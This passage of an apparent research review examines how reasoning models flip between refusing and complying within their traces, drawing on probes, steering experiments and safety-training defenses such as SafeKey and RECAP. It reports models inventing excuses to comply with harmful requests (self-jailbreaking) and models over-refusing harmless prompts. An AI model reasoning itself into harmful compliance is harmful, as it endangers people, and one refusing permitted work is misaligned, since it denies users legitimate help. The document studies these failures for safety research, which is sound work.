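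The low J in the middle could be a sign of wavering. If traces swing between refusing and complying, the two groups will overlap until each trace settles. But J also falls if the traces cover more varied topics. Take a single dimension in which the group averages are 2 apart. If each group has a variance of 1, J is 4/2 = 2. If the averages stay 2 apart but each group's variance rises to 8, J drops to 4/16 = 0.25.

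The likelier explanation seems to be that the traces' content varies more in the middle than at the ends. Every trace is starting at the first token and finishing at the last, but in between, one may restate a policy while another lists kinds of locks. Matching traces by relative position adds to the variety, because the halfway point may be the third sentence of a short refusal and the fortieth of a long plan.

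The flip counts support the same conclusion. Most traces contain no flip, and GPT-OSS-20B has the same U shape as the models that flip far more often. The model could still switch internally between refusal and compliance without a flip appearing in the trace, but most resampled answers are already stable by this stage.

J can also be low when the outcome is still readable from the model's internal activity. W adds up the variance in every dimension, so a few dimensions that separate the groups cleanly can have little effect on J when thousands of others don't. Probes trained at the middle positions would be a better test. Ri and colleagues report probe results for the prompt and the first token, but only J for the body of the trace.

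### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a different probe and found a different pattern in the middle of the trace. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, they trained the probe to tell refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chat answers, then applied it to every token of the prompt and the trace. In models with weak safety training, the probe's output, which they call the refusal score, rose gradually, stayed high through most of the trace, and fell abruptly at the last few tokens, where the model closes its thinking block. They named this drop the refusal cliff. Models with stronger safety training had little or no cliff.

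They conclude that the weaker models intend to refuse for most of the trace and that something suppresses this intention at the end. They found a small number of attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) that pushed the score down at the cliff. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the harmful-compliance rate to below 10%. This shows that those heads contribute to compliance. It is weaker evidence that the drop itself decides the answer, because disabling a head probably affects the trace and the answer as well as the few tokens between them.

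The cliff partly fits the U shape. If refusing and complying traces both have high refusal scores in the middle, they will be hard to tell apart there, and if only the complying traces' scores then drop, the groups will separate at the end. The cliff doesn't explain why Ri and colleagues could already separate the groups at the first token.

The two probes may give different results because they learned to detect different things. In Yin and colleagues' training data, all the refusals involved harmful requests, and the non-refusals were ordinary conversations. A probe trained on this data can tell the two apart by detecting a harmful topic, even if it can't detect whether the model is about to refuse. Ri and colleagues' probe had to separate refusals from compliant answers when every prompt was harmful, which is a stricter test.

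The content of compliant traces also suggests that the refusal score partly tracks the topic. Most sentences in the traces that *HarmThoughts* labelled were harmful, and many carried out the task or justified doing so. If the score measured an intention to refuse, it should fall when the model starts planning its answer, often well before the thinking block closes. A score that stays high until the last few tokens looks more like a sign that the model still represents the request as harmful.

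The cliff is also a single drop, so it can't account for repeated flips. Yin and colleagues rescaled traces to a common length and plotted overall curves, which would hide most swings in individual traces. If one trace dips at 30% of its length and another at 60%, the average barely moves. To detect flips, they would have to line the traces up at the flips.

Another of their results agrees better with the evidence on trace length. When they cut the thinking short and made the model answer, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often. Less thinking also meant less compliance in three of Ri and colleagues' four models.

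### Readings from token to token

A single trace is difficult to follow because readings from individual tokens are very noisy. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) applied probes throughout the traces of seven reasoning models to predict whether the answer would be harmful. When each reading used only one token, the predicted probability changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Such frequent, large changes can hardly all be flips, so a swing in such a probe at "but wait" would be very weak evidence of a flip by itself.

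Predictions were steadier and more accurate when probes combined each token with the earlier ones. The average AUROC was 72.0% for single-token probes and 92.5% for probes that kept the strongest signals so far. Part of this gap comes from the training data, because some probes were trained on labelled safety datasets rather than the model's own runs. Among probes trained on the model's own traces and answers, the average was about 86% for single-token probes and 96% for combined ones.

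Combined readings are poorly suited to finding flips, however. A running average responds less to each new token as the trace grows, since the thousandth token contributes only a thousandth of it. A running maximum never falls, so a strong signal from a warning early in the trace remains even if the model has since dropped the concern. The final prediction can still move in either direction, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues point out, but the method smooths the curve partly by damping the reversals that a study of flips would look for.

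On average, their curves for safe and harmful answers begin to separate at the start of the trace, as the predicted probability of harm falls for answers that turn out safe. This separation comes later than in Ri and colleagues' data and much earlier than the refusal cliff. The three groups measured different things: whether the model refuses, how closely a hidden state resembles a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. The timing therefore depends on the measure as well as the model.

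Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested their probes on harmful answers whose traces appeared safe. The probes detected only about 40% of these when set to falsely flag 5% of the other cases. Internal activity is therefore a less reliable guide when reading the trace fails.

### How excuses change perceived harmfulness

Yong and Bach come closest to measuring individual flips. They tracked two signals in s1.1-7B, one for willingness to comply and one for how harmful the model perceives the request to be. They derived both from Qwen2.5, the model that s1.1-7B was built from. For the first signal, they compared Qwen2.5's internal activity when it complied with its activity when it refused. For the second, they compared its activity when it judged a prompt unsafe with its activity when it judged a prompt safe.

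Reasoning training changed the compliance signal at the end of a harmful prompt, before the trace began, from strongly negative in Qwen2.5 to strongly positive in s1.1-7B. Common excuses such as "maybe the user" did not occur in the training data, so s1.1-7B can't have copied them from there.

In 102 hand-labelled cases, Yong and Bach also compared the signals before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence, one that contains an excuse. They then kept the earlier text unchanged and had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone.

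| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

All six kinds of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness. Imagining a hypothetical situation raised compliance most (+4.4), and assuming a benign motive lowered perceived harmfulness most (−4.1).

The comparison shows that the excuse caused the shift, since everything before it was the same. But the shift matters only if it lasts until the answer, and it may not. Yong and Bach measured it at the end of the sentence, where the hidden state reflects what the model has just written, and a sentence about writing a story is milder than one about committing a crime.

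A steering experiment, which alters a model's hidden states while it runs, makes this more plausible. When Yong and Bach raised perceived harmfulness just after an excuse, s1.1-7B refused more often, and stronger steering led to more refusals. Perceived harmfulness therefore affects the answer, although an excuse on its own might shift perceived harmfulness too little to change the answer.

Yong and Bach also followed the two signals through the wavering trace about a white-supremacist website. They report that the compliance signal rose when the model made excuses for the request, and that both signals had shifted substantially by sentence 20, so the change built up in steps rather than all at the end. Their description of the harmfulness curve is confusing because they say its values decrease while "becoming less negative". In the steered version of this trace, they intervened after the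 model suggested that the user might be curious or writing a story. This change in internal activity flipped the text and changed the answer, as the model then wrote that the user might be planning something illegal, and refused.

Self-jailbreaking in a trace doesn't always lead to compliance. About 37% of the safe answers from SAFE-s1.1-7B, the version of s1.1-7B with added safety examples, followed traces that contained self-jailbreaking. Yong and Bach attribute these refusals to the model's compliance signal, which was lower than that of s1.1-7B.

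A running total with a threshold would explain this pattern. Suppose a model complies whenever its total is above zero, each excuse adds 3, and each renewed concern subtracts 3. A trace with an excuse, a concern and another excuse could have identical text whether the total starts at −10, +10 or −1. If it starts at −10, it ends at −7 and the model refuses. If it starts at +10, it stays above zero and the model complies throughout. If it starts at −1, it goes to 2, back to −1 and to 2 again, so the model's likely answer changes at every flip.

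On this account, every flip shifts the signals a little, but most flips are performative because most prompts leave the model far from the threshold. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured where such a threshold lies. But the idea can be tested. If it is right, the same excuse should change the answer more often in runs where a probe's reading at the first token is close to the midpoint between refusal and compliance.

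### Disturbing the signals

Experiments on a larger model show why a signal that predicts refusal well may not control it. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, identifies three signals in GPT-OSS-120B. One reflects the harmfulness of the request before any deliberation, another reflects whether the prompt and the trace fit together, and the third is a refusal signal like the one found in chat models. The refusal signal distinguished refusals from compliance best, but disturbing it sent the model into endless deliberation instead of simply making it refuse more or less.

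Pushing the signal for agreement between prompt and trace in one direction made the model produce looping reasoning that expressed doubt about itself. *A Case Study* interprets this signal as a coupling that determines whether the trace can override the model's initial assessment of harm.

This suggests that natural flips might happen when a model's first impression is that a request is harmful but its trace argues for helping, and the conflict makes it keep going back to check. The experiment can't confirm this, since an artificial disturbance may produce behavior that never occurs otherwise. Measuring the agreement signal at each "but wait" in ordinary traces would test the explanation more directly. A model can also deliberate endlessly without flipping, because it can keep examining a request without taking a side.

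The trace also contributes to the refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction*, also from ICML 2026, reports that steering changed R1-Distill-Llama-8B's refusals far less often when the researchers kept the original trace than when they removed it. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that holding the trace fixed largely determines this model's answer on some prompts, but it doesn't show whether flips contribute to the effect.

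### Loops that are not flips

A model can also get stuck without any interference. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-OSS-20B on 200 prompts from a jailbreak benchmark, always choosing the most likely next token rather than sampling. On 162 prompts (81%), the model started repeating itself and never stopped. In the paper's example, it keeps writing that the policy requires it to refuse.

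The trace contains no flips, although the repetition looks like indecision. Every repeated sentence leans toward refusing, so the stance label stays at -1 until the software stops the model. The model fails to move on to the answer. A loop consists of flips only if the repeated passage turns toward helping and then back.

The way the model generates text explains much of the looping. Once a passage has appeared a few times, the most likely continuation is to repeat it, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. Lin and colleagues found that after about 100 tokens, the probability of the most likely token approached 100%. They also found that the model's attention narrowed to the most recent text, and they suggest that safety training taught it too few ways of reasoning about refusals. Prompts that differed only in the date had very different chances of ending in a loop, which is hard to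 explain if the loop came from weighing the request.

Sampling tokens at random usually breaks a repetition before it becomes a loop. Ri and colleagues used each developer's recommended sampling settings, and hardly any of their traces reached the token limit, so loops can't explain much of their flip count. Loops would matter more in a study that always picked the most likely token and treated long traces as a sign of indecision, because a model that decided to refuse in its second sentence could still get stuck in a loop and produce the longest trace.

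## Traces that reverse toward refusal, and training meant to produce them

A flip can correct a decision or spoil it, depending on its direction and on the prompt.

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flip toward refusal | Correction: the model notices the harm and stops helping | Mistake: the model talks itself out of answering an innocent question |
| Flip toward compliance | Mistake: the model finds an excuse to help, as in self-jailbreaking | Correction: the model realizes that it misread the question |

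Most of the published traces end with the model answering a harmful request, so they mainly show one kind of mistake. Ri and colleagues used a more balanced sample, in which half the prompts were harmless, and found that most flips were performative for both types of prompt. They don't separate flips toward refusal from flips toward compliance, so the share of flips that were corrections is unknown.

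That share would be less informative than it seems, because flips alternate in direction. A trace with four flips always contains two corrections and two mistakes, whatever the prompt. On a harmful prompt, a trace that leans toward refusing, then complying, then refusing again contains one mistake and one correction, and it ends where it began. A better statistic would count how many traces end on the right side, among only those that end on the opposite side from where they started. Even then, a correction in the trace matters to the user only if it changes the answer.

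### Thinking on and thinking off

Comparing a model's answers with and without a trace avoids this counting problem, because it measures the net effect of the whole trace. In Ri and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, thinking didn't change the majority outcome for most prompts. When it did, the change was mostly toward refusal in GPT-OSS-20B and toward compliance in the other three models. Either shift reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and thinking didn't improve both error rates for any of the four models.

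The majority outcome is a coarse measure. With 32 runs per condition, a drop from 32 refusals to 17 leaves it unchanged, while a drop from 17 to 16 reverses it. Ri and colleagues therefore also measured whether the refusal rate moved in the right direction and how far it moved on average. The overall result was the same, though Phi-4-reasoning was a mild exception.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* reports a worse result for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The version without thinking was 6.7 percentage points more accurate on harmful prompts and 15.3 points more accurate on harmless ones. The thinking version seems to have been worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The paper describes its deliberation as "systematically biased toward refusal", but that bias should have made it refuse more harmful prompts, and it refused fewer.

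The paper makes the same comparison in four other model families. The scores below are the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, averaged over three runs.

| Pair (reasoning / non-reasoning) | Reasoning | Non-reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 71 | 54 | +17 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 74 | 72 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 52 | 65 | −13 |
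| Qwen3-235B, thinking / not thinking | 43 | 65 | −22 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 47 | 83 | −36 |

(The +3 reflects rounding.) According to the paper, differences below 14 points are too small to detect reliably with 100 prompts of each type, so the QwQ and Gemini pairs are inconclusive. The Qwen3 pair is the best evidence about the effect of thinking itself, because its two versions share a base model. R1's advantage over V3 could come from its training instead.

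### Telling judgment from caution

A model can lower one error rate simply by accepting more of the other kind of error. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human perception and decisions, offers a way to separate better judgment from a change in caution. Suppose that each prompt produces some level of suspicion in the model, and that the model refuses when suspicion passes a cutoff. Suspicion follows a bell curve for harmless prompts and an equally wide bell curve, d standard deviations higher, for harmful ones. If the model refuses a share H of harmful prompts and a share F of harmless ones, then

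d = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Lowering the cutoff makes the model refuse more prompts of both kinds but leaves d unchanged. Only better judgment raises d.

In Ri and colleagues' main test, Qwen3-8B refuses 13.1% of harmful prompts and 6.0% of harmless ones, so its d is −1.12 − (−1.55) = 0.43. GPT-OSS-20B refuses 73.5% of harmful prompts and 44.9% of harmless ones, so its d is 0.76. GPT-OSS-20B is far more cautious than Qwen3-8B but only somewhat better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Small differences in d mean little, because a model's suspicion, if it has anything like it, may not follow the bell curves that d is based on.

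### SafeKey and the safety "aha"

Several groups have tried to train models to make the right correction. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, noticed that a trace usually starts by restating the request. The answer will probably be safe if the next sentence, the "key sentence", raises a concern, such as "Hmm, this is concerning", and harmful if it starts on the task. They call the concern a safety "aha moment".

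To check the pattern, they read 30 traces from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 30 from a version fine-tuned on safety examples. All 60 began with a restatement. In 86.7% of the distilled model's traces and all of the fine-tuned model's, a key sentence that indicated the outcome came next. Some of the distilled model's traces mentioned safety early on but still ended with an answer to the request.

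The restatement often reveals that a request is harmful. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues collected 148 restatements from cases where a jailbreak had worked on the fine-tuned model, then asked the same model to judge each request from the restatement alone. It was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 59.9% for GPT-4o. This suggests that the model had the information it needed but didn't use it. However, all 148 requests came from jailbreaks, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

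SafeKey starts from ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 harmful prompts with reasoning about safety policies and 915 harmless prompts meant to prevent over-refusal. It then adds two training objectives:

- Two small classifiers predict from the model's hidden states whether the request is harmful. One reads the prompt and the restatement, and the other reads only the restatement. Training adjusts the model along with the classifiers, so its hidden states come to carry a clearer sign of harm.
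- The model has to write the key sentence with the prompt hidden, which forces it to rely on its own restatement.

If L_text is the usual error in predicting the next token, the quantity that training minimizes is

L = L_text + 0.2 L_classifiers + 0.2 L_hidden

The last two terms apply only after 60% of the training, because introducing them earlier interfered with learning to write the traces.

The table compares the original distilled models with the same models after fine-tuning alone and after SafeKey. The harmful column averages six test sets and counts only answers that got the worst score on a five-point scale. The harmless column uses XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

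| Model size | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.9% → 25.6% → 17.8% | 5.6% → 22.8% → 29.6% |
| 8 billion | 49.5% → 23.2% → 16.3% | 3.2% → 17.4% → 21.8% |
| 14 billion | 36.9% → 17.6% → 11.1% | 2.6% → 12.6% → 16.8% |

SafeKey reduced harmful answers and increased over-refusal at every model size. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that borderline prompts are relatively rare in real use. But jailbreak attempts may be rare too, so we can't judge from rarity alone which error matters more.

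Most of the reduction in harmful answers came from the classifiers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the classifiers alone reduced harmful answers from 23.2% to 16.7%, while the hidden-prompt task alone reduced them only to 22.3%. Training a classifier on the hidden states of the whole response worked less well than concentrating on the early part. SafeKey therefore seems to help mainly by making harm easier to detect before the model starts the task.

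That is different from training a model to reverse its stance, because the key sentence comes right after a neutral restatement. The stance goes from 0 to -1, which doesn't count as a flip. One of the team's examples of an aha moment, "Wait, but isn't that really dangerous?", sounds like a reversal even when the model hasn't yet leaned toward helping.

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

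Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained models to reverse toward refusal. They first showed how strongly a model follows the start of its trace by having models continue from the first 200 words of another model's traces on 313 harmful prompts. Openings from the least safe of five R1-distilled models reduced the rate of safe answers from the other four by about 21 percentage points on average, while openings from the safest model raised it by about 20 points.

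The paper reports these changes as a 36.4% drop and a 91.7% rise, each an average of the models' relative changes. Most of the 91.7% comes from the smallest model, whose safe answers rose from 14% to 51%, so the averages make the good openings look much more powerful than the bad ones.

The training method RECAP uses reinforcement learning. For half of the safety-related prompts, it starts the model's trace with a bad opening of up to 500 words. The opening leads toward helping if the prompt is harmful and toward a needless refusal if it is harmless. The model continues the trace and answers, and its reward depends only on the answer. To score well, it has to abandon the opening, so RECAP trains corrections both toward refusal and toward helping.

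The model writes 16 continuations for each prompt. If continuation i earns reward Rᵢ, training raises or lowers the probability of its text in proportion to

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 12 continuations refuse a harmful request and receive a reward of 1, while four comply and receive 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each refusal gets +0.58 and each compliant answer gets −1.73. The method discards prompts on which all 16 continuations are good or all are bad, because equal rewards leave nothing to compare. This is probably part of why bad openings help. If a model already refuses a request every time, it learns nothing from that request until a bad opening makes some attempts fail.

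Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without bad openings. These are the error rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1:

| Test | Original | Without bad openings | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts, unsafe answers | 42.2% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts with a bad opening | 55.0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| WildJailbreak, unsafe answers | 75.6% | 27.1% | 11.3% |
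| XSTest, no helpful answer to a harmless prompt | 9.6% | 22.0% | 8.1% |

RECAP reduced both kinds of error. The gain on XSTest over the original model is only about four prompts in 250, so the main achievement is a much safer model that doesn't refuse more harmless prompts. If safe answers count as refusals, d for WildJailbreak and XSTest together rises from 0.6 in the original model to 1.4 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.6 with RECAP. The increase is far too large to come from caution alone. RECAP also reduced both kinds of error in a 14-billion-parameter model.

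This works only if the openings are bad. When Peng and colleagues used safe openings on harmful prompts, the model was less safe than with no openings, presumably because it could get its reward by following them. Using bad openings on every harmful prompt also worked less well than using them on half, because the model got no practice starting a safe trace itself.

On WildJailbreak, with no opening inserted into the trace, 74.2% of traces from RECAP-trained models contained self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In one example, a user writes a request for a gun accessory in unusual characters. Both models decode the request, but only the RECAP model then writes "But wait" and turns toward refusing. When the trace started with a bad opening, 31.1% of first reflections came in the first quarter of the model's own text, and 12.0% came as late as the last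 quarter.

A correction toward helping can look different. The RECAP model was asked how to kill a Python process and given an opening that said it should refuse. It continued as if it agreed, but the "alternative solutions" it offered were ordinary ways to stop the process. It switched from refusing to complying without ever writing that the refusal was wrong.

The model may not need to write out its reversal at all. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with bad reasoning, so that the model had to answer immediately. The RECAP version of the Llama model still gave safe answers to 98.1% of the harmful prompts, compared with 98.7% when it could keep thinking after a bad opening. The ordinary version fell from 79.2% with further thinking to 70.3% without it, so further thinking helped that version. RECAP may have taught the model to disregard bad reasoning more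 than to correct it in the trace. The model could also be reversing in the answer itself, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A repair with 50 examples

Yong and Bach got a large effect from much less safety training. They added 50 randomly chosen STAR-1 examples to the roughly 1,000 reasoning examples used for s1.1-7B, then retrained from the original Qwen2.5 model. On plain harmful prompts, harmful compliance fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. Scores on mathematics and science questions held up.

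The repair was weaker against jailbreaks. Harmful compliance on WildJailbreak fell from 90.7% to 19.7%, and from 94.1% to 24.6% for a Llama model with the same treatment. More of the same data would probably not have helped much, since a model trained on the whole of STAR-1 still complied with 21.4% of the prompts. Yong and Bach suggest that the safety examples need to include jailbreak attempts.

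The printed STAR-1 trace contains no reversal. It moves from the relevant policy to the conclusion that the request violates it, and then to a refusal, without any excuses. Yet SAFE-s1.1-7B, the repaired model, still often makes excuses before it refuses. A model can therefore produce traces that reverse toward refusal without having seen examples of them.

Yong and Bach did not measure over-refusal after the repair. In Peng and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the distilled Llama model on STAR-1 raised its failures on harmless XSTest prompts from 9.6% to 21.6%. Yong and Bach's fifty examples may do less damage than STAR-1's thousand, but a 95% refusal rate on harmful prompts can't show that the model's judgment improved.

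### Tests of nine defenses

Ri and colleagues tested nine defenses, including SafeKey and fine-tuning on STAR-1 but not RECAP, on their four models. None of the 36 combinations reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Most reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal, while some did the reverse or increased both.

The results for Qwen3-8B include some of the largest changes. SafePath inserts a five-word safety reminder at the start of the trace, while the other defenses in the table retrain the model. ThinkSafe fine-tunes the model on safety traces the model wrote, STAIR combines safety reasoning with training on pairs of better and worse responses, and RAPO rewards the model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the prompt's risk. The last column gives d, calculated from Ri and colleagues' rates.

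| Defense | Harmful-compliance rate | Over-refusal rate | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.63 |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.02 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.63 |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.78 |

SafeKey barely changes d, so a lower cutoff for refusing would explain its whole effect on this model. ThinkSafe and RAPO raise d somewhat, so they did slightly more than their failure to improve both error rates suggests. With RAPO, Qwen3-8B is about as good at telling the prompts apart as GPT-OSS-20B is with no defense.

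These gains don't carry over reliably to other models. After RAPO, GPT-OSS-20B refused harmless prompts more often (67.5%) than harmful ones (56.0%). SafeKey raised the same model's compliance with harmful prompts from 26.5% to 71.0% and lowered its over-refusal from 44.9% to 19.4%, and STAR-1 had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on outside traces may have displaced the policy reasoning that OpenAI trained into the model.

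The tests may be a little unfair to the methods. Ri and colleagues kept each method's settings largely fixed across models, including ones its developers hadn't tuned it for. They also trained SafeKey with the original learning rate but in batches of 256 to 640 examples instead of 128. But SafeKey's own results show the same drop in harmful answers and rise in over-refusal, so the settings can't fully explain it.

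Over-refusal rates also depend on the choice of harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-20B refuses 7.9% of XSTest but 44.9% of Ri and colleagues' main harmless set, so RECAP's low over-refusal on XSTest might not hold on the harder set. However, Peng and colleagues got a similar result on the harmless part of a second benchmark, FORTRESS, where the Llama model's helpfulness score rose from 90.0 to 91.8.

### What the defenses do to flips

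Three of the nine defenses insert text or checks while the model thinks to make it reconsider, but they mostly reduced the number of flips in the trace. Ri and colleagues compared total flips and meaningful flips for each of these defenses and each model, and the count fell in 22 of 24 comparisons. The largest drop came from a method called PSR on Phi-4-reasoning, where total flips fell by 95% and meaningful flips fell from 0.14 to 0.01 per trace.

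PSR may reduce the count of flips partly because it deletes harmful passages from the trace. After every 32 tokens, it prompts the model to classify the text so far as harmful or not. If the model classifies it as harmful, PSR deletes the latest passage and has the model write another. When the model turns away from a harmful plan this way, the finished trace shows no flip because it no longer contains the plan.

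The clearest exception is Kim and colleagues' reminder defense on GPT-OSS-20B, where total flips fell from 0.32 to 0.25 per trace but meaningful flips rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Harmful compliance dropped by 5.2 percentage points, but over-refusal rose by 4.3 points, so the extra meaningful flips did not clearly improve judgment.

Ri and colleagues interpret the falling counts as a loss of deliberation. That is fair if the lost flips were corrections, but a model that recognizes harm immediately has nothing to correct, and losing a flip toward compliance on a harmful prompt is an improvement. The counts are not split by direction, so they don't show which kind of flip was lost. On Phi-4-reasoning, at least, PSR probably removed some useful corrections toward helping, since over-refusal rose from 38.5% to 70.6%.

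The effect of training on flips depended on the source of the traces. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own traces, reduced both meaningful and performative flips. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use external traces, reduced flips overall but largely preserved the meaningful ones. They also made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average. Both changes would be expected if the trace had more influence on the decision, but neither method improved Qwen3-8B's ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

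RECAP is the most promising candidate for Ri and colleagues' resampling test, because it improved both error rates and models trained with it reflect more often. The test would need prompts that these models might either refuse or comply with, since they refuse plain harmful prompts nearly every time, even when the whole trace argues for helping.

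## Whether unclear rules cause the wavering

A model might waver between refusing and complying because its policy is vague, because two of its rules conflict, or because it only partly recalls rules it learned in training. These problems should produce flips in different places and have different remedies.

| Problem | Where flips should be common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is vague | Borderline prompts, near the edge of the rule | More precise wording |
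| Two rules conflict | Prompts to which both rules apply | A rule about which one wins |
| The model half-remembers its policy | Prompts that depend on the missing part | The policy text in the prompt |

The main alternative to unclear rules as an explanation is that flips are a writing habit, which many models picked up by imitating other models' traces. Finding more flips on borderline prompts wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the imitated models presumably hesitated on those prompts too. A better test would keep the prompts fixed, clarify the policy, and count the flips again. Nobody appears to have published that test for refusals, so the evidence is indirect.

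The hypothesis is about why the text wavers, so it could be true even if the answer is usually settled early, as Ri and colleagues found.

### Ambiguous moral dilemmas

The nearest evidence concerns everyday moral dilemmas. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva had language models assign blame in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They then edited the posts, retold them from another point of view, or changed the format of the instructions, and checked whether the verdict changed. They call a changed verdict a flip, but it is a difference between two separate answers and doesn't show a model changing sides within one trace.

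Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases. When a model had originally found no one at fault, edits and retellings changed the verdict 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other person. A model's inconsistency on repeated runs of the same post also predicted how often edits would change its verdict. The abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model, but a stricter test in the body gives 0.23 to 0.49. The stricter test measures inconsistency on runs other than the one that set the original verdict, so a single odd run can't inflate both the inconsistency and the rate of changed verdicts.

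Those correlations come from four models that didn't write reasoning traces. Four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, while the ordinary models changed roughly 22% to 28% when only the format of the instructions differed. Reasoning may have helped slightly, but it didn't make the verdicts stable.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for "verification" in 9,831 traces from three of the reasoning models. They use this term for passages in which a model checks its conclusion against the facts, reconsiders its first leaning, or weighs another interpretation. Verification appeared in 45.8% of traces, and it went along with instability:

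| | Traces verify throughout | No verification |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict under all three instruction formats | 37.9% | 76.2% |

Models also agreed with each other much less on posts that prompted a lot of verification (24.6%, against 81.7%), most likely because hard cases cause both the rechecking and the unstable verdicts. If one model verified on a post, other models did so 85.2% of the time, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva take as a sign that the dilemma triggers verification. But that figure may mean only that at least one of the two other models verified, in which case chance alone would produce about 71%.

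QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, verified in 63% of its traces and was the least stable of the four models, with 22.9% of its verdicts changing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe it cycling through alternatives with "but wait" without settling on consistent conclusions. They call its reasoning performative, based on their reading of the traces and its unstable verdicts. They didn't resample answers from before and after each "but wait", so some of those turns may have changed the verdict.

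The study supports the prediction that borderline cases produce more reconsideration. It can't show that unclear rules are responsible, because the ambiguity was in the cases and the models had no written policy on who is to blame in a family quarrel.

### Conflicts within a written policy

Written policies contain conflicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving honest business advice, and collected answers from 12 models.

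Three judge models, each given the full Spec, checked whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied with it. All five answers failed the check on 0.7% of requests where the answers were similar, and on 9.7% of requests where they differed most. If several quite different answers all break a rule, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule.

The principle "assume best intentions" repeatedly conflicts with the Spec's safety limits, since refusing a request can violate the principle and answering it can violate the limits. Many of the published flips show this conflict. The model first writes that something is illegal, then that the user may be a student. A model trained on both rules would have learned reasons to refuse and reasons to comply.

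However, the published trace with the most wavering came from s1.1-7B, which was not trained to reason about a written safety policy. A conflict between written rules may cause some flips, but flips can evidently occur without one.

The judges' disagreements show that the policy can be unclear even to models that have its text. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, compared with about 52% expected by chance. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the Spec lets a model push back against requests that run counter to the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the Spec allows users to have their own material transformed. Both judges had the same text, so forgetting it can't explain their disagreement.

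Zhang and colleagues compared judges with each other and didn't count how often a judge changed sides while reasoning. They also designed their requests to create conflicts, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Giving the model a clearer policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), one of several studies of how a policy's wording affects decisions, reworded and reordered the policy given to judge models. Depending on the model, 53% to 72% of the resulting verdict changes could be explained by an ambiguous case or by new wording that wasn't quite equivalent. But 18% to 43% occurred on clear cases with wording that should have made no difference. In one example, moving an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy reversed a verdict that had stayed the same in every earlier run. So ambiguity accounts for much of this instability but not all.

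Clearer instructions can also make a model more cautious without improving its judgment. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), models complied with 46.0% of requests under vague system prompts, 44.3% under explicit ones, and 41.0% under explicit ones with fallback rules. Explicit wording lowered the cutoff for refusing in 12 of the 13 models but didn't reliably improve their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. This is mildly discouraging if flips come from a poor grasp of the rule, since clearer wording should have improved that grasp.

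*DRIP-R* (2026) tested shopping agents on 80 retail scenarios under an ambiguous store policy, a clarified policy, and a fixed rule that dictated the outcome. The clarified policy improved every measure of decision quality on average, and it worked better than the fixed rule. *DRIP-R* attributes the difference to the fixed rule forcing decisions that contradict the model's own reasoning. A blunt safety rule might add to the conflict in a trace in the same way, but that would need its own experiment.

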